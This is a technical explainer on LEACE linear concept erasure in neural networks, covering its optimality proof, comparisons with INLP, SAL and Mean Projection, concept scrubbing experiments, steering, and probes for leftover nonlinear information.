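# LEACE: linear concept erasure in neural networks and what it leaves behind

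## What linear erasure guarantees and how the LEACE formula achieves it

Concept erasure methods edit the internal vectors of a neural network to remove information about one chosen property of the input, such as a person's gender or a word's part of speech. The network's *representation* of an input at a given layer is a vector of $d$ numbers, $X$. The property to remove is the *concept label*, $Z$. To test whether $X$ carries information about $Z$, researchers train a second, usually much smaller model, called a *probe*, to predict $Z$ from $X$. A linear probe computes weighted sums of the entries of $X$ plus constants. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can combine the entries in more complicated ways.

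People erase concepts mainly to make classifiers fairer and to test which concepts a network uses. A lender that screens applicants with a classifier may not want its decisions to depend on gender or race, and can remove those attributes from the representations that feed the classifier. For testing, a probe can show that a representation contains part of speech, but not that the network relies on it. Erasing part of speech and rerunning the network is a more direct test, because a drop in performance suggests that the network was using the concept. This only works if the edit leaves the rest of the representation intact, since other damage could also cause the drop.

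LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is a formula for such an edit. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can detect the concept after the edit. They also proved that no other affine edit, meaning one that multiplies the representation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, achieves this with a smaller average change.

### Four earlier methods

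Earlier methods used orthogonal projection, which removes the component of each representation along chosen directions and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects away the directions it uses, and repeats until no new classifier succeeds. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduced RLACE, a game between a linear predictor that minimises its loss and a projection that maximises it. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) proposed spectral attribute removal (SAL), which applies a singular value decomposition to the matrix of covariances between $X$ and $Z$ and deletes the directions that vary most with the concept. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around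 the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed Mean Projection, which deletes a single direction, the difference between the average representations of the two classes. For gender in word embeddings, this one projection achieved what INLP needed 10 to 15 projections to do.

Mean Projection can succeed by removing just one direction because the difference between class means is all that a linear predictor can exploit, given a careful definition of "exploit".

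### Linear guardedness

*Null It Out* used accuracy as its criterion, requiring that no linear classifier do better than always guessing the most common class. Belrose and colleagues used loss instead. Take a linear predictor $\eta(x) = Ax + b$ and a loss $L(\eta, z)$, the penalty for predicting $\eta$ when the label is $z$. Suppose the loss is convex in the prediction, so that the penalty for an average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their penalties. Squared error, the log loss of logistic regression and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex. A predictor that ignores $x$ and always outputs a constant $c$ can achieve an expected loss of $\min_c \mathbb{E}[L(c, Z)]$ at best. The representation *linearly guards* $Z$ if, for every convex loss, no choice of $A$ and $b$ achieves a lower expected loss than this.

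The central theorem of *LEACE* is that this holds exactly when every class has the same average representation. One direction of the proof takes a single line. Suppose all the class means equal $\mu$. Jensen's inequality states that for a convex function the average of the outputs is at least the output at the average. Applying it within each class gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\eta(X), Z)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid Z],\, Z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[L(A\mu + b,\, Z)].$$

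The equality holds because $\eta$ is linear, so its average over a class is its value at the class mean, which is $\mu$ for every class. The right-hand side is therefore the loss from always guessing the constant $A\mu + b$, and the linear predictor's loss is no lower.

For the converse, one well-chosen loss is enough. Take a label coded 0 or 1, and squared error. The best constant guess is $\mathbb{E}[Z]$, with expected loss $\mathrm{Var}(Z)$. Let $v = \mathrm{Cov}(X, Z)$ be the vector of covariances between each entry of $X$ and the label, let $S$ be the covariance matrix of $X$, and suppose $v$ is not zero. Now tilt the constant guess slightly, predicting $\mathbb{E}[Z] + t\,v^\top(X - \mu)$ for a small positive $t$. The expected loss becomes

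$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) - 2t\,\|v\|^2 + t^2\, v^\top S v,$$

and when $t$ is small enough the second term outweighs the third. A nonzero covariance therefore always gives some linear predictor an advantage.

That argument used covariances where the theorem speaks of means, but the two conditions are the same. A blog post by EleutherAI, the AI research group behind LEACE, gives the conversion. Let $Z_j$ be 1 for members of class $j$ and 0 for everyone else, let $p_j$ be the share of examples in class $j$, and let $\delta_j$ be the average representation inside the class minus the average outside it. Then

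$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_j) = p_j(1 - p_j)\,\delta_j.$$

The factor in front is positive whenever the class contains some but not all of the examples, so the covariance is zero exactly when the difference in means is zero. The LEACE formula is derived from the zero-covariance form of the condition.

The theorem covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not one, so a linear classifier can still predict the class well after erasure. For example, suppose each class has ten one-dimensional representations. In the first class, nine equal 1 and one equals −9. In the second, nine equal −1 and one equals 9. Both classes average zero, so the theorem applies, and no linear predictor beats a constant in squared error or log loss. Yet the rule "positive means first class" labels 18 of the 20 points correctly. A few outliers can make the class means equal even when most points in the two classes are separated.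 Haghighatkhah and colleagues identified this weakness in their own method and offered a variant based on a kind of median, which resists outliers but requires a lot of computation in high dimensions.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores above a random member of the other. Equal means do not force every linear score to an AUROC of 0.5; in the example above, the raw value has an AUROC of 0.81. The theorem does ensure that a logistic regression trained to its optimum on the same data outputs a constant, and so gets exactly 0.5. The guarantee covers linear probes trained in the ordinary way on the data that satisfies the condition, but not every threshold someone might choose by hand.

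### Deriving the eraser

An affine eraser has the form $r(x) = Px + b$. Write $\Sigma_{XZ}$ for the cross-covariance matrix, whose columns are the vectors $\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_j)$. Adding a constant leaves covariances alone, and a fixed matrix comes out in front, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(PX + b,\, Z) = P\,\Sigma_{XZ}.$$

The eraser therefore works exactly when $P$ sends every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero. Many matrices do this, including the zero matrix, which erases the entire representation. LEACE uses the $P$ and $b$ that satisfy this condition with the least mean squared change, $\mathbb{E}\|r(X) - X\|^2$.

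The best constant is $b = \mu - P\mu$, which keeps the overall mean in place, because shifting the mean would make the change larger without helping erasure. To find the matrix, we can write the part that the edit removes, $(I - P)(X - \mu)$, in terms of the *whitened* coordinates $\tilde{X} = S^{-1/2}(X - \mu)$, which are rescaled so that every direction has variance one and no two coordinates are correlated. The removed part is then $B\tilde{X}$, with $B = (I - P)S^{1/2}$, and its mean squared length is the sum of the squared entries of $B$.

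The condition $P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ dictates how $B$ must act on the columns of $S^{-1/2}\Sigma_{XZ}$: it must map them back to the columns of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, exactly as $S^{1/2}$ does. There is no freedom there. On directions perpendicular to those columns the condition is silent, and anything nonzero that $B$ does there only adds to the cost, so the best $B$ does nothing. With $Q$ for the orthogonal projection onto the span of those columns, $B = S^{1/2}Q$, and the eraser is

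$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - S^{1/2}\, Q\, S^{-1/2}(x - \mu).$$

Nothing in the argument changes if errors in some coordinates count for more than errors in others, which is why the same formula is optimal for a whole class of ways to measure the change. Read from right to left, it is a short recipe:

1. Centre the representation by subtracting the mean $\mu$.
2. Whiten it by multiplying by $S^{-1/2}$.
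3. Project, keeping only the directions that covary with the concept.
4. Unwhiten by multiplying by $S^{1/2}$, which returns the result to the original units.
5. Subtract the result from the original representation.

Fitting the eraser uses the label $Z$ only through $\Sigma_{XZ}$, and applying the eraser to a new representation requires no label. For a concept with $k$ classes, step 3 keeps at most $k - 1$ directions.

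With two classes it keeps one. Let $\delta$ be the difference in means, $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = 0]$. The cross-covariance is a multiple of $\delta$, the projection is onto the single whitened vector $S^{-1/2}\delta$, and the square roots cancel:

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - \delta\;\frac{\delta^\top S^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top S^{-1}\delta}.$$

The fraction measures how strongly $x$ scores for the concept. Its weights, $S^{-1}\delta$, are those of an ordinary least-squares regression of the label on $X$, up to scale. The edit then moves $x$ back along $\delta$ by that amount. The direction that detects the concept, $S^{-1}\delta$, therefore generally differs from the direction of the correction, $\delta$. If $S$ has no inverse, as happens with fewer examples than dimensions, a pseudoinverse is used instead. *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues,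 2026) shows that the binary formula still removes $\delta$ exactly in this case.

### Four points in the plane

An appendix to *LEACE* contains an example small enough to check by hand. The points $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 0)$ have label +1, and the points $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, -2)$ have label −1. The class means are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, so $\delta = (0, 2)$, and the overall mean is the origin. The first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 2, and their covariance is 1:

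$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $S^{-1}\delta = (-2, 2)$ and $\delta^\top S^{-1}\delta = 4$. The score of a point $(x_1, x_2)$ is $(x_2 - x_1)/2$, and the correction is $\delta$ times that, or $(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$. Subtracting it gives $(x_1, x_1)$. As a matrix,

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

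An orthogonal projection that removes $\delta$ has to set $x_2$ to zero, and the best one sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1, 0)$. The two edits compare as follows.

| Point | Label | After LEACE | Squared change | After orthogonal projection | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 4 |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
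| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | (−1, 0) | 4 |
| Mean | | | 1 | | 2 |

Both edits give the two classes the same mean, and LEACE does it at half the cost. (Both also happen to merge each positive point with a negative one, so that no classifier of any kind could separate them. That is a quirk of four symmetrical points. In general only the means coincide.)

LEACE does better because the two coordinates are correlated. The orthogonal projection replaces the second coordinate with zero, while LEACE replaces it with $x_1$, the best linear prediction of $x_2$ from the first coordinate. That prediction carries no linear information about the label, since $x_1$ has the same average in both classes, and it recovers half of the variance that the orthogonal projection removes. LEACE moves points along $\delta$ onto the diagonal line $x_2 = x_1$. The projection is called *oblique* because this line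 is not perpendicular to $\delta$.

*Null It Out* argued that orthogonal projection is the least harmful choice because it sends each point to the nearest point of the target subspace. This is true for a given target, but guardedness fixes only the direction to delete, and a tilted target can lie closer to the data on average. It need not be closer for every point. For example, LEACE moves $(-1, 0)$, which the orthogonal projection leaves in place. For any binary concept, the mean squared change is $\|\delta\|^2 / (\delta^\top S^{-1}\delta)$ under LEACE and $\delta^\top S\,\delta / \|\delta\|^2$ under the orthogonal projection through the mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first never exceeds the second, and they are equal only when $\delta$ lies along a principal axis of the data.

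The example also shows why INLP needs many rounds. Suppose INLP uses least-squares regression as its classifier. The first round deletes the detecting direction $S^{-1}\delta$, here proportional to $(-1, 1)$, rather than $\delta$. Each point keeps only its component along $(1, 1)$, which is proportional to $x_1 + x_2$. This sum is 3 and −1 for the positive points and 1 and −3 for the negative points, so the class averages are still different, at 1 and −1, and the concept is still present. A second round would remove the concept, but it would also delete the last remaining dimension. In the RLACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues proved more generally that INLP with squared error can delete more directions than the task requires.

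Mean Projection does not have this problem. Aimoldin and colleagues explain that for a binary concept, Mean Projection is the same map as SAL with one direction removed, and LEACE deletes the same $\delta$. Mean Projection therefore already satisfied the linear guarantee for two classes. In this case, LEACE adds a proof that the guarantee depends on equal class means, and it makes a smaller edit.

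### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem covers only linear predictors of the concept. A nonlinear probe can still exploit any difference between the classes other than their means, such as a difference in spread. The theorem also does not fully cover linear classifiers trained for another task. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes guarded data in four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane, where the quadrant determines a binary concept. A four-class classifier that predicts the quadrant computes four linear scores, none of which helps a linear predictor recover the concept. But choosing the quadrant with the largest score is a nonlinear step, and the chosen quadrant reveals the concept. The paper proves that this leak cannot happen when the downstream classifier has only two outputs, under a simplifying assumption about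 its probabilities. This limitation matters for fairness applications because many classifiers have more than two outputs.

The guarantee also holds only for the distribution whose means and covariances went into the formula. In practice that is the fitting sample, and new data will have slightly different means, so some linear signal can remain in them. Signal can also remain within subsets of the fitting sample. *Null It Out* warns that representations of people from many professions may guard gender overall while those of the nurses alone do not. He et al. write the overall covariance between $X$ and $Z$ as a weighted sum of the covariances within each subgroup, plus a term for the differences between subgroups. LEACE sets this total to zero, but the covariances within subgroups can still be nonzero.

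Whether LEACE's edit is the smallest possible also depends on the distribution. On data whose two coordinates are uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance one, the matrix $P$ from the four-point example produces a mean squared change of 2, compared with 1 for the orthogonal projection. The first coordinate no longer predicts the second, so copying the first into the second only adds noise.

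## Choosing and applying an edit in a trained model

Applying LEACE to a trained network requires deciding which layers to edit and how far to trust the labels. The simplest case is editing a single layer that feeds a separate classifier.

### Editing one layer

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the vectors that BERT, a language model, produced at its last layer for short biographies. A logistic regression predicted each person's profession from the single vector for their biography. After the edit, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

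The measure of bias was the gap between women and men in true positive rate, which for nurses is the share of actual nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses. The edit reduced this gap, combined over all professions, from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the gap in a profession and the proportion of women in it fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

Refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors undid much of this improvement. Accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap also rose, to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, because the averages for women and men can still differ within a profession, and a retrained classifier can pick up those differences. Anyone who erases an attribute for fairness should therefore measure the gap after the classifier's last round of training.

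The same paper used erasure to test whether BERT relies on part of speech. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags at one layer, ran the remaining layers as usual, and checked how well BERT still predicted words. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. LEACE edits before layer 8 had mild effects, and word prediction worsened most when the edit was at layer 11. Linear probes predict part of speech best from earlier layers, so the layer where a probe works best is not necessarily the one where the concept matters most to the output. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, but it had removed almost half the dimensions, so that effect is weak evidence that BERT relies on part of speech there.

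Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran this kind of test with two controls. One deletes as many random directions as the concept erasure does. If that lowers accuracy as much as erasing the concept, the drop is not evidence that BERT uses it. The unedited model predicted 94.1% of words correctly, and the edits lowered this as follows.

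| Erased property | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | LEACE | Random, as many as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency (41 classes) | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less harm than random deletion, so its results don't support a conclusion about those two. LEACE and Mean Projection both did more harm than random deletion for all three. Mean Projection caused larger drops (to 79.5%, 65.4% and 86.9%) than LEACE, so the apparent importance of a concept depends partly on the eraser used.

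The other control adds the true labels back to the edited representation. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels probably caused the drop. Accuracy recovered to between 96.6% and 96.8% after LEACE, but only to 87.1% for dependencies after INLP. The scores after LEACE are higher than the untouched model's 94.1%, so the labels may have supplied more than the erasure removed. The test also used a different output layer. A full recovery therefore doesn't prove that the edit removed nothing else. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with Mean Projection, which takes less computation, and adding LEACE when the controls reveal a problem.

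### Editing every layer

After an edit at one layer, later layers can compute the concept again from whatever nonlinear traces survive. Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduced, therefore applies the edit throughout the network:

1. Run labelled text through the network up to the input of the first layer, and collect the representations.
2. Fit LEACE to these representations and edit them.
3. Pass the edited representations through the layer to get the input of the next one.
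4. Repeat up to the last layer, saving each layer's matrix and constant for use on new text.

The fitting order matters because each edit changes the representations that later layers receive. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited network would give the later ones means and covariances that are wrong once the earlier edits are in place, so some linear information could survive.

Fitting LEACE requires only running totals for the means and covariances. In EleutherAI's Python package, described in *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, the `LeaceFitter` class updates these totals batch by batch, and the `LeaceEraser` class applies the resulting edit. Passing the text through the network is more demanding. Storing every representation between layers took up to 500 GB in the experiments of Belrose and colleagues. Recomputing them avoids the storage, but the amount of computation then grows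 with the square of the number of layers.

In some models, scrubbing made the representations grow until the network produced invalid numbers. An oblique projection can lengthen a vector: the matrix from the four-point example sends $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. SAL's orthogonal projection, $P_{\text{SAL}}$, never lengthens one. Belrose and colleagues therefore compare the total variance before and after the edit, and if it has grown they replace LEACE's matrix $P$ with a mixture,

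$$P' = \alpha P + (1 - \alpha)P_{\text{SAL}},$$

choosing $\alpha$ so that the total variance stays the same. Both matrices send the cross-covariance $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero, so the mixture does too, and the linear guarantee survives. In exact arithmetic the variance could not grow on the fitting data, because the edited covariance is $S^{1/2}(I - Q)S^{1/2}$, whose trace is at most that of $S$. If this check triggers, a likely cause is numerical error from inverting a nearly singular covariance matrix, which is worth investigating in its own right.

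Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. They fitted the erasers on about four million tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them on as many again. An automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech tags. As a control, they deleted a random subspace of the same dimension at every layer. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model uses to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The unigram baseline predicts each token from its overall frequency and ignores context.

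| Model | Untouched | Random | LEACE | SAL | Unigram baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

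The paper calls this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is harder to interpret. Three of the four Pythia models do worse after LEACE than the unigram baseline. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still predict from word frequencies, so at least some of the drop in performance probably reflects wider disruption. The network was never trained on edited representations, and its later layers may turn them into confident wrong predictions.

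The random control doesn't show how much of the increase in loss comes from the model's reliance on part of speech. It deletes the same number of directions, but a random direction probably matters much less to the network than one that separates nouns from verbs. A stricter control would erase an unrelated concept with an edit of similar size. LEACE and SAL both remove all the linear information about part of speech at each layer on the fitting data, yet SAL raises LLaMA 7B's loss by 1.51 bits more than LEACE does, and that difference must come from damage to something else. LEACE minimises squared distance, not harm to predictions, so its own increase of 1.04 bits also combines reliance on part of speech with other damage, in unknown proportions.

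In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured the two kinds of failure separately. They used probes trained on separate data to check how completely an edit removed the target concept and how much it changed another. In the BERT test, the target was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and the other concept was the grammatical number of a different noun nearby. No method was reliable at every layer. The two erasure methods they tested, INLP and RLACE, were far less reliable than edits that switched singular to plural or back. They did not test LEACE, but the same two measurements would show whether a scrubbed model has lost more than the intended concept.

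Belrose and colleagues also called for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained small transformers to translate English into Japanese or into logical formulas. They tested the models on sentences with a construction missing from the training data, such as a prepositional phrase attached to an indirect object ("gave the girl in the room a hat"). In translation, the full model got 47.0% of these sentences right, while one of its subnetworks got 91.4%. They then scrubbed phrase boundaries or grammatical dependencies, either everywhere or only for one construction. Scrubbing either one everywhere reduced the subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero, except when they scrubbed dependencies in translation. They concluded that the subnetwork uses both syntax and a method that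 does not depend on syntax.

If a network stays accurate after scrubbing, it did not need linear access to the concept. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because scrubbing may also have damaged other information the network uses.

### Steering when the labels are imperfect

Steering adds a vector to a representation to push the network's behaviour towards or away from a concept. Sam Marks and Max Tegmark showed in 2023 that the difference in means, $\delta$, works well for this. A post by EleutherAI, *Diff-in-means concept editing is worst-case optimal*, offers an explanation that allows for imperfect labels. For example, a researcher might label statements as true or false while the network represents something slightly different, such as whether most people believe them.

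Suppose the network reads its own version of the concept through a linear score $\eta(x) = \beta^\top x + \alpha$, with $\beta$ unknown. The score is *admissible* for the researcher's label $Z$ if its expected loss on $Z$ is strictly lower than the best constant guess's. This assumption is weak because it only requires the network's concept to predict the researcher's labels at least slightly. The loss must be convex and monotonic, where monotonic means that raising the score never increases the loss when $Z = 1$ and never reduces it when $Z = 0$. Log loss and hinge loss both qualify.

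Every admissible score has $\beta^\top\delta > 0$. To see why, suppose instead that $\beta^\top\delta \le 0$. Then the average score in class 1 is no higher than in class 0, and the overall average $m$ lies between the two. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\eta(X), Z)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid Z],\, Z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[L(m, Z)].$$

The first step uses Jensen's inequality. The second replaces each class average with $m$, which never lowers the score in class 1 or raises it in class 0, so by monotonicity the loss does not increase. But $m$ is a constant guess, so the score's loss is no lower than that of the best constant, which contradicts admissibility. The post also proves a converse, that any $\beta$ with $\beta^\top\delta > 0$ becomes admissible when multiplied by some positive number and paired with a suitable $\alpha$.

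Now add a step in some direction $u$ of length one. The score changes by $\beta^\top u$ per unit of step. With $\beta$ unknown, a cautious choice of $u$ maximises the worst case,

$$\max_{\|u\| = 1}\; \inf_{\beta \text{ admissible}}\; \beta^\top u.$$

The direction $\delta/\|\delta\|$ raises every admissible score, by the result above, and any other direction lowers at least one of them. Suppose another direction $u$ has a component $v \neq 0$ perpendicular to $\delta$, and take $\beta = \delta - \lambda v$. Then $\beta^\top \delta = \|\delta\|^2 > 0$, so some positive multiple of $\beta$ is admissible, but $\beta^\top u = \delta^\top u - \lambda\|v\|^2$ is negative for large $\lambda$. The only other direction with no perpendicular component is $-\delta/\|\delta\|$, which lowers every admissible score.

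The four points from the previous section show how a perfect probe can give a misleading direction for an edit. In that example, $\delta = (0, 2)$, and the best probe direction, $(-1, 1)$, separates the two classes perfectly. Suppose the network's score uses the coefficients $(3, 1)$. Their dot product with $\delta$ is 2, so they are admissible up to scale. A step of $(0, 1)$, along $\delta$, raises this score by 1, while a step of $(-1, 1)$, along the probe's weights, changes it by $-3 + 1 = -2$. The probe finds the combination of coordinates that best predicts the researcher's label, but the network may respond to a different combination.

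The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. Suppose an admissible score is mixed with the best constant guess, with weight $t$ between 0 and 1 on the score. By convexity the mixture still beats the constant, so it is also admissible, but its coefficients are only $t\beta$. As $t$ approaches zero, so does the effect of steering. The worst-case effect along $\delta$ is therefore zero, and along every other direction it is negative.

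Label errors can also change the length of the estimated $\delta$. If an annotator flips 30% of the labels at random in two balanced classes, the measured difference in means keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its length. Systematic errors can change its direction too. In experiments with corrupted training data, *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) found that a wrong length can harm steering even when the direction is right. Outlier-resistant estimates of the means helped in some cases, as did tuning the step length. Steering can also fail with clean labels. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links poor steering to cases where the differences between individual training examples point in many directions, so their average describes few of them well. Such a concept may not have the linear score that the theorem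 assumes.

Steering can also remove a concept. The standard method takes $s$, the difference in means scaled to length one, and replaces a representation $h$ with $h - (s^\top h)\,s$. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is LEACE when the representations have mean zero and identity covariance, which putting $\mu = 0$ and $S = I$ into the binary LEACE formula confirms. Without those conditions, the standard method amounts to Mean Projection, which generally makes a larger edit than LEACE.

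Doubling LEACE's correction reverses the sign of the covariance with the concept, which swaps the two classes. Gaintseva and colleagues compared this swap with ordinary steering and with their own method, MidSteer, which changes one concept into another without changing the second into the first. In one test, they tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat.

At strength 3, ordinary steering left the toxicity score almost unchanged (0.369, against 0.371 without steering), while the LEACE swap lowered it to 0.344 and MidSteer to 0.309. At strength 5, ordinary steering also reduced the model's score for handling unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10, but with the other two methods that score stayed at about 8.5. All these edits are affine, so engineers can merge them into the weights of a preceding linear layer, and the edited model runs as fast as the original.

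### When the true label is available

In interpretability experiments, researchers often know the true label of every example they edit. Oracle LEACE uses it to make a smaller edit:

$$X' = X - \Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}\,(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z]),$$

where $\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the label's covariance matrix. The formula predicts the representation from the label by least squares and subtracts that prediction, keeping the overall mean in place. For a binary concept, EleutherAI showed that it reduces to

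$$X' = X + \big(P(Z = 1) - Z\big)\,\delta.$$

The edit shifts every point in a class by the same vector, so that the two class means become equal. With balanced classes, class 0 moves by $+\delta/2$ and class 1 by $-\delta/2$, where $\delta$ is the class 1 mean minus the class 0 mean.

The danger is that the shift itself depends on the label. Suppose the classes are balanced and $X$ is a single number, either 0 or 1. In class 0 it equals 1 with probability 1/2, and in class 1 with probability 3/4. The best possible classifier guesses class 1 when $X = 1$ and class 0 otherwise, and is right 62.5% of the time. The means are 0.5 and 0.75, so $\delta = 0.25$. Oracle LEACE adds 0.125 to every value in class 0 and subtracts 0.125 from every value in class 1:

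| Class | Values before | Values after | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0.125, 1.125 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | −0.125, 0.875 | 0.625 |

The means now agree, so the linear guarantee holds. But the classes no longer share any values, so a nonlinear classifier's accuracy rises from 62.5% to 100%. Even a single threshold at 1 now classifies 75% of cases correctly, which is possible because the guarantee does not cover accuracy.

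Erasure can *backfire*, making the concept easier to learn than before. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that neural networks trained from scratch on data edited by Oracle LEACE often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. QLEACE, a later label-using eraser that also equalises covariances, can backfire too. EleutherAI's post advises against training deep networks on such data and suggests using Oracle LEACE on frozen models, which cannot adapt to the traces that the edit leaves.

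Plain LEACE cannot add information in this way. Once fitted, it computes the new representation from the old one alone, and by the data processing inequality this cannot increase the information about the label. In the example above, it replaces every value with 0.625, which completely removes the concept and everything else. Its mean squared change is 15 times that of Oracle LEACE.

EleutherAI also derived an intermediate option, Free Form LEACE, which allows any function of the representation, including nonlinear ones, but does not use the true label. It replaces the label in the Oracle formula with its expected value given the representation, $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Z \mid X = x]$:

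$$r(x) = x - \Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ff}^{+}\,\big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big),$$

where $\Sigma_{ff}$ is the covariance matrix of $f(X)$. Because the edit depends only on $x$, it cannot add information about the label either.

For a binary concept with $p = P(Z = 1)$, the mean squared change under all three methods is $p(1 - p)\|\delta\|^2 / \rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of the label's variance that the method can predict. This is the share explained by a linear regression on $X$ for LEACE, the share explained by the best predictor of any kind for Free Form LEACE, and 1 for Oracle LEACE. Free Form LEACE therefore helps most when a nonlinear probe predicts the concept much better than a linear one. However, estimating $f$ is difficult, especially in high dimensions. EleutherAI suggests training a neural network to do this on a large dataset, but if the network's estimates are poor, the class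 means may still differ after the edit, in which case the linear guarantee fails.

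## Testing an erased representation for what remains

Suppose a representation is a single number $x$. In class 0, $x$ is −1 for half the examples and +1 for the other half. In class 1, $x$ is always 0. Both classes have mean zero, so no linear predictor beats a constant guess, and LEACE changes nothing because the means don't differ. But $x^2$ is 1 for all of class 0 and 0 for all of class 1, so it separates the classes perfectly.

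A network can reach the same result without squaring. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, and two of these are enough:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The average of $|x|$ is 1 in class 0 and 0 in class 1, so a layer that computes $|x|$ makes the concept linearly readable again. Concept scrubbing would remove this linear information at the input to the next layer, but the current layer may already have used it by then.

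*LEACE* suggested that linear erasure might be enough in deep networks, because interpretability research had found that networks often encode features in linear subspaces. But a concept with a clear linear direction can also leave nonlinear traces, and LEACE removes only the direction. The paper also argued that if no predictor in some family can beat a constant guess, the network cannot use the concept either, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the network. Linear predictors are much less expressive than several layers of a transformer, so a linear guarantee doesn't show that those layers can't use the concept.

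### Four tests

A test needs a newly trained probe, because an existing output can stop detecting a feature while the representation still contains information about it. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained 30 small autoencoders (networks that compress an input and reconstruct it) to stop outputting one feature, while keeping the compressing part fixed. The output's AUROC for that feature fell from 0.853 to 0.504, where 0.5 is chance. Restoring only the constant added to that output raised the AUROC to 0.820.

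The following order runs from the failure that is easiest to fix to those that need a different method:

1. Train a linear probe on new data. One set of examples fits the eraser, another trains the probe and a third scores it. A probe that beats chance usually indicates sampling error in the eraser, which more fitting data should reduce.
2. Train a nonlinear probe on the same split. If it does much better than the linear probe, the classes still differ in something other than their means. More data for LEACE will not help.
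3. Train and score probes separately within each class of the main task. Success here means that someone who knows the task label can still recover the concept.
4. Train the main-task classifier on the erased representations, then train a linear probe on its output probabilities. If this probe beats what the true task label alone would allow, the classifier's outputs disclose the concept.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

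A score of 0.5 on the fitting data is guaranteed, so only new data can reveal linear leakage. He and colleagues estimate how much linear signal to expect there. In whitened coordinates, the squared length of the remaining difference in means is roughly

$$\frac{d - 1}{n\,p(1 - p)},$$

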